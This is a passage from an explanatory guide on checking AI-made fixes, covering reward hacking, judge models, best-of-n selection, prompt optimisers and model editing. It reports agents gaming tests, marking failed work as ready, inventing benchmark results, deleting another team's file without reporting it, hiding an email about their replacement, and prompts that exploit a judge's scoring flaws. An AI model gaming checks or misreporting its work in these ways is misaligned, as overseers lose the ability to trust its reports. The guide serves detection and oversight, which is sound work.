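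The risk of detection does not explain every case, though. The same researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to make a dashboard draw in under 150 milliseconds without changing the picture, and to undo its work if it failed. The model learned that the automatic test for speed and correctness was switched off. In one run, it got under the limit by altering the picture, noted that nothing would catch this, and marked the work as ready. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs. The researchers restarted that run from just before the decision. When they added a message that the test was back on, the cheating stopped. A message that the test was still off had little effect, so merely mentioning the test was not what stopped the cheating.

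In another run, the timings were erratic because the machine was overloaded. The model never measured a time below 150 milliseconds, but it added up rough estimates, got 149, and marked the work as ready. Switching the test back on did not help here. The model marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 continuations without the message and in 55 of 57 with it. It seems to have convinced itself that it had succeeded, or at least that the work was worth testing. The record is therefore worth checking for estimates used in place of a failed measurement.

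When a test suite contained one wrong test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was much more likely to write code that special-cased the tests if a single failure meant a score of zero than if it got credit for the tests it passed. In one version of this task, giving the model a way to ask the user a question cut special-casing from 12.2% of runs to 0.4%. A reviewer who finds a special case should check whether the agent had any honest way to finish the task.

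The model's reasoning text can mislead a reviewer by showing no sign of a plan to cheat, or by suggesting a motive that may have had little effect. In 38 of 100 continuations of the run with erratic timings, DeepSeek V4 Pro invented benchmark results for its description of the change, and nothing in its reasoning showed a plan to do so. Elsewhere, shortly before cheating, it wrote sentences that look like admissions of motive, such as "I want to pass". When the researchers had it write something else at those points, it cheated only about 5 percentage points less often, which could be chance.

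### Held-out tests, file checks and judge models

Most teams don't have time to read every record in full, so they need automatic checks to pick out the suspicious ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three such checks with human review. It tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, a file of test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit all four. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

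| Check | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, 4 were honest: 3 were too slow and 1 missed an edge case | Some of Claude Code's shortcuts passed both sets |
| Detecting edits to the test files | Gemini deleted the test script several times after passing, apparently to tidy up, and its solutions were correct | Any cheating that leaves the test files alone |
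| GPT-5 as judge, reading the solution | 3 in 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code | 2 of 12 solutions that the human reviewers counted as gaming |

On problems with sound tests, the judge missed nothing the reviewers knew of and raised one false alarm. Its other errors were on nine ambiguous problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers or contained mistakes. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added very little to a good judge model.

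*SpecBench*, described earlier, relies on held-out tests, and the two results are compatible because the tests differed. In *EvilGenie*, the held-out tests were drawn at random from the same pool as the visible ones. One kind of shortcut solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for every large one. If 0 is usually the right answer, this works on both sets of tests. *SpecBench* used held-out tests that combined features in ways the visible tests did not. The programs also differ in size. A judge can read a whole contest solution at once, but not a program of 100,000 lines, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges did much worse on the larger code of SWE-bench in *ImpossibleBench*.

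Held-out tests measure whether the program works, while a judge that reads the code can find out how the program got its score. Some of Claude Code's attempts to hard-code answers failed even the visible tests, so comparing scores would not have found them. Whether the program works usually matters more when deciding to release a fix, but how it got its score usually matters more when deciding whether to trust the same agent with the next fix. Held-out tests can also serve as a low-effort first filter, because on problems with sound tests the only outright cheat that passed every test was a Gemini run that had edited the test script but submitted a correct solution.

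### How hard to look

How closely a reviewer should read a fix depends partly on how often the agent that made it cheats. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The table adds rates from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

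| Model | Runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A low average doesn't rule out a high rate on a particular task. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. Rates also differ between kinds of work. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's tests of hacking skills, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of 475 runs each.

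The measured rate of cheating also depends on how closely someone looks. *Every Model Cheats* describes two earlier audits of a set of hacking challenges, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, respectively. Its own audit examined 1,518 runs one by one and found that 37.1% of passes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating. The figures are not directly comparable because the three audits covered different models and counted different things, but a team that finds almost no cheating should review how it searched.

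Specification gaming also happens outside code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a sales agent can reach its quarterly target only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an assistant hides an email that recommends replacing it. The researchers detect this by comparing how it treats an email about replacing a different assistant. Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. These models are now old, so the explanations matter more than the ranking.

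The researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained model gamed more often, with a relative increase of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training used code. More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

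Telling a model not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed to begin with. The instruction almost eliminated invalid sales but helped less with code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that a prompt can forbid only the exploits its writer has thought of.

The base rate of gamed changes also affects how often a judge model's alarms are correct. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's GPT-5 judge, working on longer and more varied tasks than theirs, wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of gamed ones. Suppose a team's judge has the same error rates and examines 1,000 changes. If 1% of them are gamed, it flags about 8 of the 10 gamed changes and about 46 of the 990 honest ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct.

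| Share of changes that are gamed | Flagged changes that are gamed | Unflagged changes that are gamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 67% | 2% |
| 50% | 95% | 15% |

If the agent seldom cheats, the reviewer can let unflagged changes through this check but has to confirm each alarm before acting on it. If the agent cheats half the time, an alarm is almost certainly right, but about one in seven unflagged changes is also gamed, so someone has to read every unflagged change.

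### How far to trust the inspectors

The judge's error rates are uncertain. *EvilGenie* tested its judges on only 12 cases of gaming, and 2 misses in 12 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 2% to 48%. The human reviewers examined the 27 problems that an automatic check had flagged or that looked doubtful, but only a sample of the rest, so a cheat that fooled every check could have gone uncounted.

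A judge model may also overlook poor work that involves no cheating. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model whose own work falls short of a standard may also fail to notice when another agent's work does, although judging a task is different from doing it. A model should not be the only inspector of its own fix, because it may repeat the mistake it made when writing the fix.

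There is less evidence about human reviewers. *EvilGenie* used their verdicts as the correct answers, so it could not measure their mistakes. Two results from earlier checks suggest caution. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted, and students judging whether edits were safe were right only slightly more than half the time until they also saw the tests. Reviewers therefore need the results of the other checks beside them as they read. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite work in which models trained with flawed rewards learned to deceive human graders, so reviewers should give very little weight to a persuasive hand-off message.

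A team can estimate how often its reviewers miss changes that game the test by planting some among the ordinary ones. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted changes, the estimated miss rate is 25%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The planted changes should include some that look harmless, such as a test script that silently cleans up its input, because a reviewer who catches every change with a pasted test message may still miss those.

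Using both a judge and a person helps most if they miss different things. If the judge misses one gamed change in six, the person misses one in four, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 4% of gamed changes will get past both when the person reads every change. If the person reads only what the judge has flagged, the pair will miss everything the judge misses and some of the rest, about 38% in all. The person should also read a random sample of the changes that the judge has passed.

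## Prompts and outputs chosen by repeated scoring

One person wrote the new spam prompt, but a team can also have an optimiser write many prompts and keep the one that scores best on the 1,000 test messages. The more prompts the optimiser tries, the more of the best one's lead can be due to luck.

Suppose an optimiser generates useless prompts. Each prompt changes 90 of the old prompt's labels, and each change is as likely to correct a label as to break one. The prompts' scores will scatter around 820 with a standard deviation of √90 ≈ 9.5 messages. On average, the best of 40 such prompts will score about 840, and the best of 1,000 will score about 851, just above the edited prompt's 850.

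A test on fresh messages exposes this kind of lead but not the scorer's own mistakes, and selection also favors candidates that benefit from those mistakes. In *SpecBench*, the search kept a lookup table instead of a working compiler because the table scored higher.

### How selection finds a scorer's mistakes

The simplest kind of selection is best-of-n. A model writes n answers to the same request, a scorer grades them all, and the system returns the one with the highest grade. The scorer is often a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

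Suppose that one answer in 200 is bad but gets the highest possible grade. The chance that at least one such answer appears among n is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 8% for 16 answers and 72% for 256. Whenever one appears, a bad answer is selected. With 256 answers to choose from, an error that affects 0.5% of all answers therefore affects about 72% of the selected ones, even though the scorer is no worse than before.

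Wahi gives an example that is small enough to calculate exactly. A model can produce five outputs, and two different scorers grade them.

| Output | Share of samples | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A is nearly right about the three common outputs but overrates the two rare ones. To find what best-of-n returns, list the outputs from the lowest score to the highest and let Fᵢ be the share of samples that score no higher than output i. Best-of-n returns output i with probability

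Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ,

because all n samples must score no higher than i, but not all of them lower. With scorer A, this gives the following averages.

| Samples (n) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Quality more than doubles with eight samples, because they usually include output c and seldom include e. Beyond eight, the score keeps rising while the quality falls. With 256 samples, the result is worse than taking the model's first answer.

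### Why a small change can still be harmful

Developers often try to limit this damage by keeping the system close to the base model, the one they started with. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the base model's probability of output y and q(y) is the probability after selection, the divergence is the sum of q(y) × log(q(y)/p(y)) over all outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, Ahmad Beirami and colleagues proved that it is at most

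log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. The limit is 0.19 for 2 samples, 1.2 for 8, 1.8 for 16 and 4.5 for 256, so even heavy selection moves the system only a moderate distance by this measure.

The divergence doesn't show whether the change improved the system, though. Scorer B overrates output a, which is worthless but the most common. Choosing between only two samples with scorer B lowers the average quality from 0.31 to 0.18, with a divergence of at most 0.19. Choosing among eight samples with scorer A improves the system, though the divergence may be six times as large. Limiting divergence gives some protection against errors that are rare in the base model, but not against those that are already common.

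A weaker guarantee does hold. The gap between the average score and the average true quality can grow by at most M√(d/2), where d is the divergence and M is the width of the range of the scorer's errors, from its worst underestimate to its worst overestimate. Scorer B's errors run from −0.05 to 0.90, so M is 0.95. With two samples, the gap can grow by at most 0.30, and it actually grows by 0.23. If M is 1, the limit passes 1 at 20 samples and no longer rules anything out, because the gap could not grow by more than 1 anyway.

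### When the true score falls

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's outputs against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Later work shows that the fall is common but not inevitable. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four courses that the true score can take as selection gets stronger:

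- It rises throughout.
- It rises, then falls.
- It falls, then rises.
- It falls from the start.

The theorem that the true score changes direction at most once needs a further assumption about how quality varies with the score. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of outputs are bad, the next 49% good, the next 0.9% bad and the top 0.1% good. Best-of-n then returns a good output 49% of the time with one sample, 93% with 8, 40% with 500 and 99% with 5,000. Because the success rate can rise, fall and rise again, a team should measure the curve rather than assume its shape.

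Errors tend to gather among the highest scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes this and the later fall to unusual responses, which appear only when n is large and which the reward model saw too rarely in training to judge well.

Best-of-n, which always takes the top-scoring of n answers, can go wrong even when the scorer misjudges only a small share of answers. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and built a scorer that was right about all but the top-scoring 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. They compared best-of-n with a rule that picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is small, all answers are almost equally likely to be picked, and as it grows, the rule approaches best-of-n. From about 50 samples onward, the random rule gave an average true reward 10% higher than best-of-n.

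They also trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% label noise, and used them to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They could find the best number of samples when selection helped at first and then hurt. If a reward model conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all.

To find the peak, the team needs a set of outputs that have both the everyday score and a more trustworthy grade, such as one from a person. It calculates the winner's average trustworthy grade at several values of n and uses the n with the highest average. It needs to repeat this if it changes the model or the scorer.

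### Weights, selection and prompts compared

Retraining a model, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt can all exploit the same flaw in a scorer. For example, if a judge model scores long answers higher, training can make the model wordier, selection can pick its wordiest answers, and a rewritten prompt can tell it to elaborate. The three methods differ mainly in what lasts and what a reviewer can inspect.

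| | Retraining the weights | Selecting outputs | Rewriting the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | The model | Which sample the system returns | Instructions and examples |
| What usually limits it | Computing power, data, KL divergence | Number of samples | Number of trials, edits and examples |
| What a reviewer can inspect | Weights, which are hard to interpret | Every candidate and its score | Every changed line |
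| Main risk | An exploit becomes part of the model and is hard to trace | More samples find rarer scoring errors | A short line changes behaviour on many inputs |

Wahi argues against ranking the three methods by safety. A method that can reach more behaviours can in principle reach worse ones, but a particular search may never find them. Limits on one method don't carry over to another. A rule that allows two edits per round limits how much text a reviewer has to read but not the KL divergence, because one sentence can change most of the answers.

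The methods can also compound each other's errors. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of answers that fool the scorer from 0.5% to 5%. With best-of-16, the share of batches containing at least one such answer would then rise from 8% to 56%. If the team later trains a model on the winning answers, the exploit will persist even after the team restores the old prompt. The team therefore has to test the combined system as well as each part.

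### How a prompt optimiser works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a widely used prompt optimiser. One language model does the task, and a second rewrites the first one's instructions. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) describe the procedure in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They ran it with batches of ten tasks, 50 validation tasks and a limit of 1,000 scored answers.

1. **Start a pool.** At first it contains only the existing prompt.
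2. **Try a prompt.** GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training tasks.
3. **Rewrite it.** The second model reads the prompt, the tasks, the answers and their scores, then proposes a new version.
4. **Compare.** GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score improves, it scores the new version on the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.
5. **Choose what to develop next.** GEPA considers every prompt that has the best score on at least one validation task. It picks one at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks.
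6. **Stop.** When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Step 5 keeps prompts that handle particular cases best, even if their average score is poor. For example, if only one spam prompt recognises fake parcel notices, it is kept, and a later version may combine its rule with others. If the search always developed the prompt with the best average, it could get stuck on one that happened to do well early.

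Luck can affect the result at two steps. With ten tasks in a batch, one lucky answer can be enough to pass step 4. GEPA then picks the final winner by validation score, so the reviewer still needs a locked set that GEPA never used.

An optimiser also needs tasks on which better prompts get clearly higher scores. *p1* (2026) finds that optimisation works when different prompts get widely different scores, and that adding more tasks shrinks those differences, especially when the tasks are varied. It therefore optimises on a few tasks where the prompts' scores differ widely. Those tasks may not represent ordinary use, and the paper leaves open when success on them predicts success on the full range. A team that speeds up its search this way therefore needs a broad final test even more.

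### Wahi's production cases

Wahi ran prompt optimisers for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. Several results looked good but hid failures, including the copied vocabulary and saved answers described earlier.

| What happened | Reported result | What it concealed |
|---|---|---|
| An optimiser deleted a judge's scoring rubric | The judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | The judge had stopped producing ratings |
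| An optimiser copied a judge's favoured vocabulary | The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The system was no better at finding defects |
| Agents read saved answers | 100% of cases passed | 68.1% passed without access to the answers |
| Wahi tuned a judge on 15 code directories | 80% agreement with the reference ratings | 51.9% agreement on all 54 directories |

In the first case, the judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimiser had to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One proposed prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote unstructured prose without ratings, and the program that read its answers filled in a 3 for each missing rating. These constant 3s were closer on average to the experts' ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the optimiser promoted the placeholder prompt.

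Testing on fresh code would not have exposed this, because a constant 3 would probably have done well there too. Checking that every answer contained a rating would have caught it. Wahi's text says that only a human audit caught the prompt, but a table in the same report includes it among the automatic rejections.

The second optimiser received no hint that the judge gave higher scores for certain words, but it still began every explanation with a stock preamble full of them. No rule forbade this, and the agents did not need access to hidden files to do it.

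The drop from 80% (12 matches in 15 directories) to 51.9% (28 in 54) is harder to interpret. If the 15 were among the 54, as the report implies, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. But engineers had rated only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had rated the rest, so differences between the engineers' ratings and the model's may explain part of the drop.

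Wahi also tried to make the code judge more accurate by rewriting its rubric. The judge matched the reference rating for 25 of 54 directories at the start and for 23 to 25 after each of four rewrites. The fifth change kept the rubric the same but made the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised the matches from 23 to 28. This change takes little effort and is worth trying, but it is not an established improvement, because 28 is only three more than the starting figure and each result comes from a single run.

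### An acceptance rule for automatic edits

After these failures, Wahi divided the work so that no component could both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses the failures, a second drafts an edit, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. A coordinating agent applies the edit and runs the tests. Let S be the current prompt and p the proposed edit, and let R be the share of training cases passed. M(p) is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check and 0 otherwise, and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves. The system

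- applies the edit only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1, and
- keeps it only if R(S with p) ≥ R(S).

The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection, however good it thinks the edit is. The mechanical checks reject an edit in any of these cases:

- It adds more than one example.
- It changes more than two instructions, or five if the diagnosis called for a larger restructuring.
- It tells the model to open files, search, run commands or call outside services.
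- It leaves the prompt unreadable to the program or alters the required output format.

These checks use far fewer tokens than the test does. In a run with 100 cases, the three models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose, draft and review an edit, while testing it used about 45 million. Rejecting a bad edit before the test therefore saves nearly all the tokens a round would use.

The Teacher handles questions that a simple program can't answer, such as whether a rule generalises. Wahi's test is whether the rule would still be correct if somebody replaced every test case. For the spam filter, "block messages from Parcel-Fee Ltd" is probably correct only for the test set, while "block messages that demand a card number to release a parcel" states a policy. A rule with a specific number can be legitimate if the number comes from company policy, or memorised if the optimiser inferred it from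 three failures. The wording may be identical in both cases, so the reviewer has to ask where the number came from.

Over about 50 rounds on ten test sets, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the score, three told the model to use tools, two added too many examples, one was the placeholder rubric, and one came from an agent that passed an impossible canary case.

### What the rule did not stop

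The six changes that lowered the score had all passed the mechanical checks, and the Teacher had approved them. One of them cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system reversed all six only after running the tests, so the Teacher's approval is weak evidence that an edit works.

The rule also keeps any edit that maintains the judge's score, and copying the judge's vocabulary raised that score. The system's warning sign is a training score that rises while the held-out score does not. This check would probably miss the copying too, because the same judge grades both sets. Similarly, an optimiser deleted tax rules to agree with a corrupted label, and the deletion also improved the score.

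The system can also warn of overfitting when there is none, if the held-out set is as small as most of Wahi's. An edit that repairs 5% of cases and breaks none will leave the score on eight held-out cases unchanged 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). If the training score has risen, the system will then warn of overfitting.

Wahi reports other weaknesses. The drafting model retains the Teacher's objections for up to three attempts, so an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only satisfy the Teacher's objections. The scan for tool instructions detects only listed phrases. The written guidance allowed four instruction edits and three examples, but the mechanical checks allowed only two edits and one example, so the drafting model could follow its instructions and still have its work rejected.

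All of this comes from one author's field report on a single family of models, mostly in legal work. The test sets had between 9 and 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. Wahi ran each measurement once, and the system is private, so outsiders cannot rerun it. The report shows that these failures happen, but not how often, and it does not compare the optimiser with and without the acceptance rule.

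### Whether the prompt reveals the exploit

One advantage of an optimised prompt over a retrained model is that a reviewer can read it. Biddulph and Carroll tested how much this helps by deliberately rewarding the wrong behaviour in three settings.

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward goes to the hinted answer where there is one and to the correct answer elsewhere.
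- **Trusting users.** A simulated user asks about a delusional idea. If notes on past conversations show that the user trusts AI uncritically, the reward goes to agreement. If they show scepticism, it goes to a sensible reply.
- **Word chains.** The model links two words through common phrases and has to list possible faults in its answer. A judge reads the whole reply, so admitting a fault can cost the model its reward.

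One study optimised prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B with GEPA and separately trained the same model by reinforcement learning. For each answer that used the exploit, a judge model checked whether the optimised prompt or the trained model's written reasoning clearly stated it. Among systems that used the exploit often, the optimised prompts stated it more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did in all three settings.

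The difference was greatest for word chains. When the optimiser was told to look for exploits, 93% of its prompts stated the exploit, compared with 1% of the trained models' reasoning texts. One prompt told the model to write "Valid" confidently for each connection and never to express doubt. With trusting users, about 45% of the reasoning texts from the trained models that exploited most stated the exploit. A stronger judge would probably have put this nearer 75%, because it is often unclear whether a piece of reasoning admits to anything. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning texts but only 4% of the prompts.

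Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the lines that caused the exploit. On average, this lowered the reward that GEPA had been optimising and raised the true reward, which measures the behaviour they wanted. With the word chains, the result depended heavily on knowing what to delete.

| Word-chain prompt | Answers using the exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| As optimised | 47% | 0.39 |
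| Cleaned by a model told what the exploit was | 25% | 0.49 |
| Cleaned by a model given only a general definition | 43% | 0.41 |

The model given the general definition did not remove lines such as "Do NOT include critique", because it had no information that users had asked for a critique. In the other two settings, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. Whoever cleans a prompt should therefore be able to see the original request.

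Deleting the obvious line from a prompt may not be enough, so the reviewer needs to rerun the tests after each deletion. One cleaned prompt still included an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model kept supporting delusions with pseudoscience. Another described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often.

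Removing lines that have no effect also makes a long prompt easier to check. One word-chain prompt was cut from 1,787 characters to 663, and its reward rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.65. In all three settings, prompts could be cut by more than half with at least 95% of the reward preserved and the exploit still stated in the text.

Biddulph and Carroll's results have important limits. They chose exploits that need no reasoning, which puts methods that read a model's reasoning at a disadvantage. In a complicated coding exploit, the reasoning might reveal as much as the prompt. In three of their four versions of GEPA, they also told the optimiser to look for exploits. Without that instruction, only one word-chain run produced prompts that often led the model to exploit. Those prompts stated the exploit in 32% of cases, which is still well above 1% but comes from a single run.

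A prompt may also leave out a fault that the model already has. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said, so the prompts contained no instruction against it. And an instruction that looks harmful may have little effect. Of 56 hinted-question prompts that led to the exploit at most 20% of the time, the judge flagged 30, mostly because they contained the instruction, even though the model didn't reliably follow it. A test is needed to find out how the model responds to a prompt, although reading the prompt can show what the optimiser tried.

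### Which edits carry over to other tasks

An optimised prompt is often the starting point for the next one, so a team may want to know which kinds of edit generally help. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for such patterns in the logs of three optimisers, with five models and 11 benchmarks. Their main analysis compared 2,095 pairs of successive prompts and adjusted for measured differences between them, such as length and room for improvement. Four patterns remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

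| Edit | Type of task | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds redundant or irrelevant information | Step-by-step sequences | −6.0 points |
| Tells the model to monitor its own reasoning | Step-by-step sequences | +6.2 points |
| Adds general orders such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Asks for brevity or simplicity | Logic | −8.3 points |

None of these is a general rule. The mathematics result comes largely from one benchmark, MultiArith, where the unadjusted drop was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on the other benchmark. The models also started at 97% on mathematics, so they had far more room to fall than to rise. Optimisers tend to add general orders when a prompt is already failing, and they often change several things at once, so the edit may not have caused the loss. Gong and Wen therefore describe their results as associations.

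Some weaker patterns reversed between tasks. Adding redundant information was associated with a gain of 3.2 points on common-sense questions but a loss of 6.0 points on sequences. A line that worked in the company's spam prompt is therefore worth trying in a prompt that sorts customer complaints, but it still needs to be tested there.

Edits that help separately may not help together. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an optimiser added three refinements at once to a prompt that had scored 63.6% on validation tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The training scores looked encouraging, but the validation score fell by 3 points. An ablation might have shown which refinement lowered the score.

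The position of an edit can matter as much as its wording. One of Wahi's prompts began a section by telling the agent to read a file, which made four test cases time out when the agent had no tools. An exception added below that instruction fixed two of them, while nearly the same words placed above it, with a statement that they took priority, fixed all four. An optimiser that only appends new rules can therefore produce a prompt that leads the agent to follow older instructions over newer ones, so a reviewer should read the whole prompt from the top, not just the latest addition.

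## Fixes made by retraining or editing a model

Suppose no prompt gets the spam filter much past 850, so the team retrains the model on 5,000 labelled messages and the score rises to 910. The retrained model differs from the old one only in its weights, so the reviewer can't check the fix by reading the change, but can still run all the other earlier checks.

### Why nobody can read the change

A common low-cost way to retrain a model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, by a matrix of weights W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, so that the result becomes

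y = Wx + BAx.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, a typical setting, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers (2 × 8 × 4,096), and a model has many such matrices. A reviewer could not tell from reading all these numbers whether the filter now blocks bank alerts.

Retraining on spam can also affect how the model handles other text, because the added term BAx is zero only for inputs that A turns into zeros, and the training doesn't make A do that for text other than spam. If the company uses the same retrained model to answer customers' questions, those answers may change as well.

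Reading a model's training examples is a poor way to find out what it learned from them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers that contained insecure code without saying so. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to some questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Selective Generalization* reproduced the effect in a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by training it on harmful medical advice. It then tested whether about 300 examples of good behaviour could confine the harm to medical questions.

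Deleting the bad examples from the training data may not remove the behaviour. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines unwanted habits that models pick up when they learn to imitate another model's answers, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For both of these habits, replacing the answers to a small set of prompts with answers from a different model removed the habit, but deleting those prompts and their answers did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the remaining data carry the behaviour. A team that removes every bad example from its training set therefore still has to test the retrained model as thoroughly as if it had removed none.

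The effect of retraining also depends on the starting model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents. A dataset that fixed one model may therefore not fix another.

### Editing a single fact

Model editing is a narrower change than retraining. An editing method locates weights that matter for one fact and calculates an adjustment to them, instead of training on many examples. Suppose the model behind the spam filter has learned that the company banks with Northbank, but the company has since moved to Eastbank (both banks are invented). Let f be the old model, f′ the edited one, x the question and y the new answer. Researchers usually apply three tests.

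- **Reliability:** the edited model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit, so f′(x) = y.
- **Generalisation:** it gives the new answer to rewordings of that question, such as "Who holds the company's accounts?"
- **Locality:** it answers unrelated questions as before, so f′(z) = f(z) for any unrelated question z.

An edit can pass all three tests and still leave the model inconsistent. If the company banks with Eastbank, genuine alerts about its account now come from Eastbank, and an alert that claims to come from Northbank deserves suspicion. These consequences are neither rewordings of the edited fact nor unrelated to it, so none of the three tests covers them. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, to test such consequences. The editing methods of the time often failed to update the implied facts. Stating the new fact in the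 prompt did better than any of them.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Wanli Yang and colleagues, found that even the basic success rates reported in earlier studies were too high. It used editing methods to correct mistakes that models had made on ordinary question-answering datasets. The methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the earlier studies. Much of the difference came from how those studies had scored the answers.

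Earlier studies often tested edited models with teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct words so far and asks the model only for the next one. Suppose the right answer is "Eastbank of Leeds" and the model would write "Northbank". The model gets the first word wrong, but the tester supplies "Eastbank", and the model correctly continues with "of" and "Leeds". It scores two words out of three, even though it would have given a user the wrong answer. Many studies also cut each answer off at the length of the correct one, so anything false the model wrote after that didn't count.

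Edits also interfere with one another. When Yang and colleagues applied edits in sequence, as a team maintaining a live system would, the editing methods failed within 1,000 edits. A reviewer should let the edited model write its whole answer without help, ask about things that follow from the new fact, and rerun the tests for old edits after each new one. For a fact that may change, such as the name of a bank, a line in the prompt is easier to check and undo than an edit to the model.

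### A3: from one bad example to a training set

A team retraining a model to stop a bad behaviour usually starts with one or two examples and has to work out how far the behaviour extends. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent that automates this work. Their main target was Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open model. One of the faults they tried to fix was sycophancy, meaning here that the model drops a correct answer when the user objects.

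1. **Describe the failure.** A3 starts from one example and writes a hypothesis about what triggers the behaviour.
2. **Vary the hypothesis.** Each new hypothesis makes at most two changes to an earlier one, for example to the topic or the structure of the conversation. A3 sees how often the earlier ones triggered the failure before it proposes more.
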